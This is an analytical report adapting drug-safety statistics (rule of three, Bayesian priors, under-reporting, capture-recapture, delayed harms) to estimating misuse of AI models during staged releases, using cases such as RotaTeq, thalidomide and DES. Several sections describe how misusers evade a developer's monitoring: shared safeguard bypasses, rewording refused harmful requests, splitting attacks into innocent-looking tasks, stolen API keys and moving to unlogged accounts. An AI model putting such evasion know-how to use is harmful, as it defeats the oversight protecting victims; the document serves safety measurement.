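### Trials with more than 60,000 infants

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. Merck then had to show before licensing that RotaTeq did not carry a similar risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains how the company designed its trial to test this.

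The plan called for at least 60,000 infants, half of whom would receive a placebo. Intussusception affects about 50 infants per 100,000 in a year, and the researchers planned to follow each infant for a total of 102 days after the three doses. They therefore expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants.

With so few cases, the trial could not rule out a small increase in risk. For the trial to succeed, Merck required the 95% upper limit on the vaccine group's risk to be no more than ten times the placebo group's risk. If there had been eight cases, the vaccine would have met this criterion only if four or fewer were in the vaccine group. If the result was unclear, the researchers would add 10,000 infants at a time, up to 100,000.

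An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to and could recommend stopping the trial if too many were in the vaccine group. It watched the first week after a dose most closely, because most of RotaShield's cases occurred then and few infants would fall ill by chance in so short a time. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk reached the stopping limit 85% to 91% of the time. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of stopping the trial early, partly because the board reviewed the data after every case.

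The trial needed one extra group of 10,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 who received the placebo, within 42 days of a dose. After adjustment for the trial's design, the estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. A trial of GSK's competing vaccine, Rotarix, in more than 60,000 infants also showed no added risk.

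Both vaccines later turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) covers 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and estimates about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received one. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused about half a case among the 34,035 infants in Merck's trial. The trial was designed to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's and was big enough to do so, but it was far too small to detect a risk one-seventh that size. Both vaccines remain in use because they prevent so much serious illness.

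A developer can follow Merck's approach by choosing an earlier failure that a stage must be able to detect. If a previous model led to one confirmed fraud per 10,000 accounts, the developer can make the next stage large enough to detect fraud at that rate, and disclose that it will not detect much rarer harms.

### When accounts are not independent

The *N* in the rule of three is the number of independent chances for a case to occur. A stage may have far fewer independent chances than accounts. The reselling network that Anthropic discovered ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so in the worst case every account in the example stage could belong to one customer.

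Less extreme clustering is common when a developer admits organisations. Employees of one hospital share the same rules, monitoring and kind of work. If one of them has no wish to misuse the model, the others probably don't either, so the hundredth account with no detected misuse from that hospital adds little evidence beyond the first ten.

Medical researchers correct for this with the design effect. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* gives the usual formula:

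design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average number of people in a group. The ICC (intraclass correlation coefficient) measures how alike people in the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people in different groups and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of accounts by the design effect gives the effective number of accounts.

Suppose the 20,000 accounts belong to 400 organisations with 50 accounts each. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the effective number of accounts is about 5,800. The upper limit rises from one case in 6,700 accounts to one in 1,900, so there could be up to about 52,000 cases among 100 million users instead of 15,000. If everyone in an organisation behaved identically, the stage would provide only as much information as 400 independent accounts. The correction is rough when there are no cases, because the developer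 has no data for estimating the ICC. It can use a value from an earlier release or try several.

A shared bypass is harder to correct for. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will publish a working bypass in any 90-day period, that one account in 1,000 will use it for harm if they do, and that there is no misuse otherwise. The average rate is one case in 5,000 accounts, so if cases were independent, a 90-day stage with 20,000 accounts would have only a 2% chance of ending without one. The actual chance is about 80%, because that is the chance that nobody publishes a bypass.

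For this risk, the stage provides one observation, a 90-day period in which no bypass appeared. Putting *N* = 1 into the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance of a bypass per period, so the developer has learned almost nothing about how often bypasses appear. It would take 14 quiet periods, or about three and a half years, to bring the limit below 20%. Admitting more accounts would not help much, except that more people might look for a bypass. After launch, millions of people can look for one, so the chance per period is likely to rise.

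The developer should therefore report two upper limits. One covers misuse by people acting separately and is calculated from the effective number of accounts. The other covers events that would affect many accounts at once and is calculated from the number of periods observed. The second limit will usually be too high to be useful, and the developer will then need evidence from people paid to search for bypasses.

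### What earlier evidence adds to a zero

The rule of three leaves out what the developer knew before the stage began. The developer may have years of data from an earlier model, or its testers may have broken the new model's safeguards in an afternoon. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. Before seeing the new data, the analyst writes down a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate. The analyst then updates the prior with the result.

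For rates, statisticians often use a family of priors called beta distributions, which have two settings, *a* and *b*. Such a prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* cases in *a* + *b* accounts. After *N* more accounts without a case, the average estimate of the rate is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *N*)

The table applies five priors to the quiet stage with 20,000 accounts. The last three use invented evidence.

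| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Average estimate of cases among 100 million users | 95% upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All rates equally likely | 1 case in 2 accounts | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 cases in 1 account | 2,500 | 9,600 |
| Previous model's record, at full weight | 10 cases in 500,000 accounts | 1,900 | 3,000 |
| Previous model's record, at one-tenth weight | 1 case in 50,000 accounts | 1,400 | 4,300 |
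| Testers easily broke the safeguards | 2 cases in 4,000 accounts | 8,300 | 20,000 |

The quiet stage is the same in every row, but the upper limit ranges from 3,000 cases to 20,000. The first two priors are supposed to be neutral. The choice between them can matter a great deal when there are no cases, as Winkler and colleagues show, though in most problems the data soon outweigh it. Both priors also treat a misuse rate above 50% as just as likely as one below 50%, which nobody believes.

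They argue that analysts should instead use a prior based on what they know. For the new contrast agent, they started from the old agent's rate of 0.15% and assumed a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. The prior had the weight of only 28 patients, yet it cut the limit by a factor of 16 because it put most of its probability on rates very close to zero, which a result of no cases could not contradict.

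This makes priors risky when the developer wants to launch. If it assumes that the new model is about as safe as the last one, a quiet stage will seem to confirm that, even though the stage added little evidence. In the table's third row, the 20,000 new accounts lower the average estimate only from 2,000 cases to about 1,900. Developers usually stage a release because the new model can do things the old one could not, so the old record deserves less weight. The developer should choose its prior before the stage starts and publish the results under both that prior and a sceptic's. If the two results lead to different decisions, the stage has not provided enough evidence to choose between them.

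Someone who needs a single best guess without choosing a prior can use a formula from *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson. When there are no cases among *N* accounts, the formula estimates the rate as 2/(5*N*). For 20,000 accounts this is one in 50,000, or 2,000 cases among 100 million users. The paper also warns against multiplying several 95% upper limits together, because the product is far more pessimistic than a 95% limit.

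An upper limit is not always the cautious choice either. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of Winkler's co-authors, tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. About 13,000 other babies had already correctly tested negative. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, 100% using a false-positive rate of zero, and 5.3% using a prior based on expert advice. A developer would face the same problem with the first alert from a classifier that has never raised a false alarm. Using the upper limit for the false-alarm rate would make the developer too quick to dismiss the alert.

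### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

The methods so far treat all accounts without a case the same. But a model that refuses a harmful request may have been almost certain to refuse, or may have had a one-in-ten chance of complying. Researchers can learn from refusals by measuring that chance.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict failures in a large release from a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same request many times and then give a harmful answer. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by running the request many times or, for one particular answer, by calculating the probability directly from the model.

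Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, but a larger release will include more unusual requests, some of which are more likely to work. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows predictably as the number of requests rises. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and look at the ten highest scores in the test. Among high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending this line gives an estimate of the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

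A developer can forecast how often requests will produce harmful answers without having seen one. Suppose the worst request in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a billion (10⁹) tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in a million (10⁶). The exponent fell by a third, from 9 to 6, when the number of requests grew tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 460.

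To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For Claude models from 2024, they used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

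A factor of ten is a wide margin for a launch decision. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, not only the worst ones. Most of the tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the original method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would get such an answer more than half the time.

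The method forecasts what the model will do with a given set of requests, but not how many people will make such requests, because the researchers chose that number. If the worst request in 100,000 has a one-in-460 chance of working, the danger depends on whether the public sends a hundred requests of that kind or a million, and on what people do with the answers. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in the large release resemble those in the test, but attackers who meet a refusal will often reword their request, and their second attempt may be much more likely to work.

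Even so, the method could help a developer learn more from a stage in which no harm was observed. If users made 500 harmful requests and the model refused them all, the developer could run each request several hundred times. Elicitation probabilities close to zero would be some evidence that the safeguards have a margin of safety against requests like these. If several requests worked once in 50 tries, the developer would know that the model's refusal of all 500 was partly luck.

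## Correcting for misuse that nobody detects or reports

The upper limits calculated so far assume that if the developer saw no cases, there were none. But the stage with 20,000 accounts could have included a dozen successful frauds, and the developer's count would still be zero if they went unnoticed or if nobody traced them to the model.

A case of misuse enters the count only if someone notices it, reports it and links it to the model. Suppose a fraudster uses the model to write emails that appear to come from a company's finance director. The company may pay a false invoice and never find out. If it does find out, it may tell only its bank, because the mistake is embarrassing. Even if it reports the fraud to the police, they may be unable to tell that a model wrote the emails, let alone which one.

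If victims notice half of the frauds and report 40% of those they notice, and investigators link 30% of the reported ones to the model, the detection sensitivity, written *s*, is

*s* = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%

The weakest step depends on which event the developer counts. The developer's logs already store a harmful output with the account that requested it, so linking the two is easy, and the main danger is that no classifier or reviewer notices the output. A completed harm can be missed at any of the three steps.

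### How much drug harm goes unreported

Medical researchers have measured under-reporting many times. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the side effects researchers found through intensive data collection with those that doctors and others had reported to a spontaneous reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the reported share ranged from 2% to 18%.

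More recent estimates are similar. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, cite Swiss studies in which health professionals reported only 3% to 12% of hospital admissions caused by drugs. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, warn that most of the older studies are probably out of date, because reporting rules have changed and patients now submit many reports themselves.

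Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, underreporting was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals it was still 95% for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national reporting programme. In two Australian studies of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, staff reported fewer than half of the cases.

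A doctor can hardly overlook peeling skin, so most of these cases must have been lost at a later step. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, physicians' reasons for not reporting included that the reaction was already well known (76%) and that they were unsure the drug had caused it (66%). *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of the reasons. In 86% of the studies, professionals did not know what to report or how, in 85% they lacked the time or motivation, and in 45% they were afraid of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found similar reasons among patients, some of whom think that reporting is the doctor's job.

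An employee at a partner organisation who sees a colleague using a new model suspiciously might keep quiet for any of these reasons. The employee may also fear that the organisation would lose its access to the model because of the report.

Reports that do arrive may contain too little information to link the harm to its cause. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough to judge whether the drug was responsible. Several studies in other countries found much better records, so a good reporting system can reduce this problem.

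For mild harms, the share reported can be far below 6%. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, studied glaucoma eye drops made by their employer. Researchers telephoned 246 patients in Peru three times over 60 days and recorded 94 reactions, all mild. Over five and a half years, the company had sold 195 million daily doses in 13 countries and received 75 spontaneous reports. Adjusted for the number of doses, that is about one report for every 16,600 reactions. The comparison is rough because patients do not use every dose a company sells, but it shows that no single underreporting rate applies to every kind of harm.

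### What makes reports rise and fall

The number of reports can change even when the amount of harm does not. Reports about a drug often increase during its first two years on the market and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* also describes how publicity about a side effect increases reports of it, both for the drug in the news and for similar drugs. Many such reports about one drug can hide the same side effect in another.

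These patterns are not universal. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the Weber effect for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The effect of publicity is also hard to prove in a particular case. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that German reports about two ADHD drugs peaked in 2013, and suggests only that published warnings might have contributed.

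New rules can have a larger effect than either. From November 2017, drug companies in the EU had to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the European database. Dubrall and colleagues found that the number of German reports per 10,000 patients with prescriptions rose from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Most of the increase came from patients reporting non-serious reactions. The rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 from 2012 to 2020.

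A newly launched model attracts researchers and journalists who are looking for failures. They may find a larger share of its misuse in the first month than six months later, when they have moved on to a newer model, so a decline in reports may not mean that misuse has declined. In a confidential preview, outsiders are likely to find a very small share of the misuse, because victims and investigators cannot attribute it to a model they have never heard of.

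### Correcting the upper limit

If an account produces a case with probability *p*, and each case has probability *s* of entering the count, the account produces a visible case with probability *p* × *s*. When the developer sees no cases, the rule of three limits this product to 3/*N*. Dividing by *s* gives the upper limit on the true rate:

*p* ≈ 3/(*N* × *s*)

The table applies this to the quiet stage with 20,000 accounts.

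| Detection sensitivity | Equivalent number of fully monitored accounts | Upper limit on the rate | Possible cases among 100 million users |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 15,000 |
| 70% | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 21,000 |
| 40% | 8,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 38,000 |
| 6% | 1,200 | 1 in 400 | 250,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 1 in 67 | 1.5 million |

If only 6% of cases are detected, the limit rises from one case in 6,700 accounts to one in 400. The 6% figure comes from medicine and is used here as an illustration, not a measurement of AI monitoring. A developer that scans every conversation might detect far more than 6% of harmful outputs, but the share of completed frauds that anyone traces to its model could be well below 6%.

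Low sensitivity also makes a stage less likely to reveal any misuse at all. If the true rate is one in 5,000, a sensitivity of 6% cuts the stage's chance of showing at least one case from 98% to 21%. The developer would need about 250,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of seeing a case at that rate. If a case does appear, there are probably others, since a sensitivity of 6% means an average of about 17 real cases for each visible one.

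The correction can be combined with the one for accounts that are not independent. In the earlier example, 20,000 accounts spread over 400 organisations were equivalent to about 5,800 independent accounts. At 6% sensitivity, that number falls to about 350, and the upper limit is roughly one case in 116 accounts.

### Planting test cases

A developer can estimate the sensitivity of its monitoring by planting cases of misuse, called seeded cases, and counting how many the monitoring finds. Testers use accounts that look like any others and get the model to produce outputs that meet the written case definition. The reviewers must not know which accounts belong to testers. A seeded case counts as found only if a reviewer records it as a case and identifies the right account, because a real case would not be counted if a classifier flagged it and nobody followed up.

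Suppose the monitoring finds 21 of 30 seeded cases, or 70%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 85%. For the quiet stage, a sensitivity of 70% gives an upper limit of one case in 4,700 accounts, and the low end of the interval gives one in 3,400. Using the low end gives a more cautious limit than a 95% limit because it combines two pessimistic assumptions. If the monitoring found 210 of 300 seeded cases, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 75%.

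Testers can use seeded cases even when a stage has produced no real ones. But seeded cases cannot show how many victims would notice and report a harm, because the testers do not defraud anyone.

The estimate is also likely to be too high, because real misusers adapt. Testers tend to copy known kinds of misuse, such as those found in the 832 accounts that Anthropic caught and studied, and a developer's classifiers are best at catching the kinds the developer has caught before. After a ban, a real misuser can open a new account and try something different. The people who remain active are increasingly those the monitoring misses. Some misusers hide what they are doing from the start, like the state-sponsored group that split its attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks.

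Suppose half of all misusers behave like the testers, and the monitoring finds 70% of their cases. The other half adapt, and it finds only 10% of theirs. The overall sensitivity is then 40%, and the upper limit on misuse is one case in 2,700 accounts. To measure sensitivity to misusers who adapt, the developer could give some testers several weeks, let them learn from each ban and pay them for every case that goes unnoticed. It should report these testers' results separately.

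### Comparing two incomplete lists

Another method, capture-recapture, uses real cases. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time.

Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 cases, and outsiders such as security companies and journalists find 20. Eight cases are on both lists. The monitoring therefore found 8 of the outsiders' 20 cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all cases, its 40 cases imply a total of about 100:

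40 × 20 / 8 = 100

The two lists contain 52 different cases, so about 48 of the estimated 100 are on neither. Because only eight cases are on both lists, the estimated total is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 150.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, used this method to estimate how many kidney injuries drugs had caused at a French university hospital. They found 445 cases by searching six months of hospital records. The national database of spontaneous reports had 36 cases from the same hospital and period, and 27 of these were also among the 445. The estimated total was 445 × 36 / 27, or 593, with an interval from 485 to 702. Only 6.1% of the estimated total had reached the database, although French law requires health professionals to report such reactions.

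Sensitivity also varied within the hospital they studied. The database included 10.5% of the injuries that began before admission, compared with 3.0% of those that began in hospital. Among the cases on either list, staff had reported 19 of the 93 most severe but only 9 of the 262 mildest.

### When the two lists are not independent

The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. This is often false for misuse. A careless fraudster who reuses a well-known scam is easy for both a classifier and a journalist to find. Such cases increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

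Sharing information has the same effect. Suppose the outsiders tell the developer about eight of the 12 cases it missed, and it adds them to its list. The developer's list grows to 48 and the overlap to 16, so the estimate falls to 48 × 20 / 16, or 60, although the actual number of cases has not changed. The developer should therefore record how it first learned of each case and leave any it learned of from the outsiders off its list.

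The estimate can also be too high. If outsiders search mainly where the developer cannot look, the overlap might be two cases instead of eight, and the estimate would be 400. Missed matches also raise the estimate. An outsider may describe a phishing campaign and the developer an account, without either realising that these are the same case. If this happened to two of the eight matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

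With only two lists, the developer cannot test statistically whether they are independent. Rey and colleagues had this problem and relied on the argument that the hospital department behind their records did not usually report side effects. A third list lets the developer check for some kinds of dependence, but no number of lists can reveal people who never appear on any of them. If another 150 cases came from misusers too careful for either the monitoring or the outsiders to find, the true total would be 250, but the two lists would not change.

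Capture-recapture also needs cases, so it cannot help if the developer found none during a release stage. The developer could instead apply it to an earlier release, or to a more common and less harmful kind of misuse, and assume that its monitoring works about as well for the harm it cares about. In the medical studies, reporting rates differed greatly between kinds of harm, which suggests that the developer should test this assumption.

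### Thalidomide in the United States

The American trials of thalidomide were an early limited release in which almost nobody kept count. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea and sleeplessness. It could severely damage the embryo if taken during a period of about two weeks early in pregnancy. Worldwide, an estimated 10,000 or more children were born with shortened or missing limbs and other defects.

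The US company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA for approval of thalidomide in September 1960. At the time, companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use without the FDA's permission. Richardson-Merrell distributed about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to roughly 20,000 patients, including hundreds of pregnant women. The company used the programme partly to promote the drug, and its sales staff told doctors that they did not have to report their results. Many doctors kept poor records or none, and some patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

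The warning about birth defects came from countries where the drug was on sale, not from the programme. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked thalidomide to the malformations, and the Australian obstetrician William McBride published the same suspicion in December. The United States avoided a larger disaster because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. The FDA later identified 17 affected births in the country, some of them to women who had obtained thalidomide abroad. When it tried to trace the remaining tablets in 1962, many doctors could not say who had received them.

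The programme had about 20,000 patients, which made it as large as the example stage. Applying the rule of three to all of them would have put the upper limit for an unseen harm at one in 6,700. But only women in the critical weeks of pregnancy could have shown this harm. If there were 50 such women, and doctors would have linked 6% of the malformations to the drug and reported them, the corrected limit is 3/(50 × 0.06), or 100%. Even if the drug had harmed all 50 pregnancies, there would have been about a 5% chance of receiving no reports.

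After Congress tightened the law in October 1962, companies had to keep proper records and notify the FDA before testing a drug on people. A developer that gives a model to partner organisations can impose similar conditions itself. For example, Google DeepMind requires its Fairwind partners to track which employees use the model, so it is possible to find out later who had access.

### What the developer of a hosted model cannot see

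A developer's logs are far better than the records of most thalidomide doctors, but they have gaps. Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. An automated classifier may still check these conversations as they happen, but if it misses misuse, nobody can review the conversation later. The developer keeps ordinary logs only for a limited time.

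Misuse through stolen API keys can also go undetected. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use the model, and anyone who copies it can use the model under the customer's name. Vetting customers does not prevent this, because the thief never applied for access. The customer may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. The developer may see a sudden change in the account's activity, but a careful thief can stay within the customer's normal pattern of use.

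Logs seldom show what users do with the model's answers, so the developer can learn of a resulting fraud or break-in only from victims, the police, security companies or the people who committed it.

These gaps lower the overall sensitivity, which is an average weighted by where the misuse takes place. Suppose 70% of cases occur in accounts whose conversations the developer keeps, and it finds half of those. The other 30% occur where it keeps nothing, and it finds 5% of those. The overall sensitivity is

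0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%

If misusers learn which accounts the developer cannot review and 80% of cases move there, overall sensitivity falls to 14%, even though the monitoring works as well as before. A developer that plants test cases only in accounts it can review would still measure 50%. It should therefore plant test cases in every type of account and publish the share of usage for which it keeps no conversations.

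### What developers have to report

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Place and law | Status | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
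| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| European Union, AI Act | Duty in force since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

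These duties cover only a small part of misuse. In California, developers generally have to report misuse only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ordinary fraud and most computer break-ins fall far below that. A limited release could involve hundreds of frauds without the developer having to report any of them to California, so the absence of such reports is little evidence of how much misuse occurred. The EU defines reportable harm more broadly, and its definition can include a single death or serious harm to someone's health or property.

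Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a wider reporting system for AI, modelled on those for drugs and transport. Reporting would at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. They argue that broad or vague duties would discourage people from taking part or make the important reports hard to find among poor ones. The German figures partly support this worry, since the new duty more than doubled the number of reports in a year without increasing the number of serious ones.

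People may not comply even with a narrow duty to report. Swiss law requires health professionals to report only drug reactions that are serious or not mentioned on the drug's label, yet they reported only 3% to 12% of drug-related admissions. AI developers may do better because there are few of them and regulators can watch each one closely, but they would be reporting failures of their own products, whereas doctors usually report failures of someone else's. Even full compliance would leave out cases that nobody has noticed.

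Searching for cases can uncover more of them than requiring people to report them. Weber and colleagues used diagnosis codes to pick out likely drug reactions among about 23,500 admissions to four Swiss hospitals. They read 814 patient records and confirmed and reported 200 cases. The same hospitals had previously sent in an average of 18 reports a year. The researchers typically took one minute to dismiss a record and eight to document and report a real case.

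## Allowing for harms that appear late

At a sensitivity of 6%, the upper limit for the quiet stage was one case in 400 accounts. That figure assumes that no more cases will be detected after the stage ends. But a fraudster who joined in the last week may still be writing emails at that point, and a company that paid a false invoice in the second month may not find out until its accountants check the year's books.

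### Where the time goes

The latency of a case is the time from a user's first access to the model until the developer counts the resulting harm. During that time the user learns how to misuse the model, prepares an operation and carries it out. The victim then has to discover the harm, and someone has to link it to the model. The durations in this table are invented.

| Part of the latency | Fraud with false invoices | Attack with a new weapon |
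|---|---:|---:|
| Learning to misuse the model | 5 days | 1 month |
| Preparing | 10 days | 18 months |
| Acting | 2 days | 1 day |
| Discovery by the victim | 30 days | Same day |
| Link to the model | 30 days | 3 months |
| Total | 77 days | About 22 months |

The fraudster finishes in 17 days, but the developer doesn't hear about the fraud for another 60. The weapon takes far longer to prepare, but its victims notice at once. A developer can shorten the wait for the fraud by arranging for banks and police to report suspicions to it. No similar arrangement would shorten the wait for the weapon, because nearly all of that time is preparation.

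The delay also depends on which event the developer counts. In both examples, the model may produce harmful output within the first few weeks, long before anyone is harmed.

### The share of cases that has surfaced

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of eventually detected cases that have surfaced within time *t* of first access. If the stage has produced no visible case, the upper limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*N* × *s* × *F*)

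where *N* is the number of accounts and *s* the detection sensitivity. If half of the detectable cases have surfaced by the end of the 90 days, the limit for the quiet stage rises from one case in 400 accounts to one in 200. At that rate, 100 million users would produce 500,000 cases.

This assumes that all 20,000 accounts had access from the first day. Developers usually admit people in batches, and the later batches have had less time to produce a visible case. Suppose that 15% of detectable cases surface within 30 days, 35% within 60 and 50% within 90.

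| Accounts | Days since first access | Share surfaced | Equivalent fully followed accounts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 90 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 35% | 1,750 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 15% | 1,500 |
| **20,000** | | **29%** | **5,750** |

The last batch contains half the accounts but provides only about a quarter of the evidence. With a sensitivity of 6%, the upper limit is now one case in 115 accounts.

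If the developer waited another 30 days without admitting anyone, and 60% of cases surface within 120 days, the total would rise to 9,000 equivalent accounts and the limit would improve to one in 180. The developer would have needed about 22,000 more accounts in the last batch to reach the same limit without waiting.

*F* is measured from each account's first access, so it already allows for late joiners having less time to misuse the model. The developer should not also reduce *N* by converting accounts to account-days.

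### Counting the delay only once

The sensitivity *s* is the share of cases that someone eventually detects. Suppose that 100 frauds occur and investigators eventually trace six of them to the model, three of them by day 90. Then *s* is 6%, *F* is 50%, and the share visible on day 90 is 3%.

A developer that measured its sensitivity on day 90 would get 3% directly. If it also divided by *F*, it would count the delay twice, and the upper limit would rise from one case in 200 accounts to one in 100.

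The same mistake can happen with planted test cases. If the developer stops checking after 30 days, the cases not yet found include both those reviewers will miss and those they would have found later. The developer should record the date on which reviewers find each planted case and keep checking until new finds have almost stopped. The final share found then estimates *s*, and the dates show how much of *F* is due to monitoring. The dates do not measure how long real misusers take to prepare or real victims take to complain.

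### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors once gave to pregnant women to try to prevent miscarriage. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that two to four million women received it. Some of their daughters developed clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, most often around age 20.

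Between 1966 and 1969 Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, treated several young women with vaginal cancer. The hospital had never recorded the disease in a woman under 50. In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) compared each of eight patients with four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all the mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, bleeding and X-rays. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the 32 other mothers.

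Eight patients were enough because this cancer was almost unknown in young women and the two groups of mothers differed sharply. Later in 1971, the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

The eight cases were a tiny part of the total. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that a follow-up study in 1972 included 91 patients, and that Herbst's registry held nearly 500 by 1981 and about 700 by 2014. If the final total were 700, about 1% of cases would have surfaced by the time of the first paper, 13% a year later and 70% after ten years. The first-year increase came largely from doctors recognising existing cases. The registry also missed some later cases because reporting declined after a US privacy law took effect in 2003.

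A clinical trial could hardly have detected this harm. In the early 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago gave DES to about 840 pregnant women and found that it did not prevent miscarriage. About one exposed daughter in 750 develops the cancer by age 50, so the expected number of cases among these women's roughly 420 daughters was 0.56. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter for 50 years, they would have had a 57% chance of seeing no cases. If a trial ended at birth, researchers could not have seen any cases, however many women they enrolled.

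More than 50 years after the first paper, it is still unclear when the risk ends. White and colleagues compared American women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors prescribed DES most often, with women born earlier. At ages 45 to 49, the later-born women had 3.2 times the expected number of cases (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 15.8). The comparison is crude because most women born in those years were not exposed to DES, which would tend to make the risk look smaller. *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol* (Boekel and van Leeuwen, 2025) describes a Dutch study of 12,249 exposed women that is addressing the same question.

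### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, caused harm that appeared within months or a few years. Even so, how soon researchers detected the harm depended on how long their trials lasted and which events they counted.

In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. The paper, published in 2000, reported 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks that the paper left out because they came after the cut-off date for cardiovascular events. The cut-off for stomach and bowel events, which were less common with rofecoxib, was a month later.

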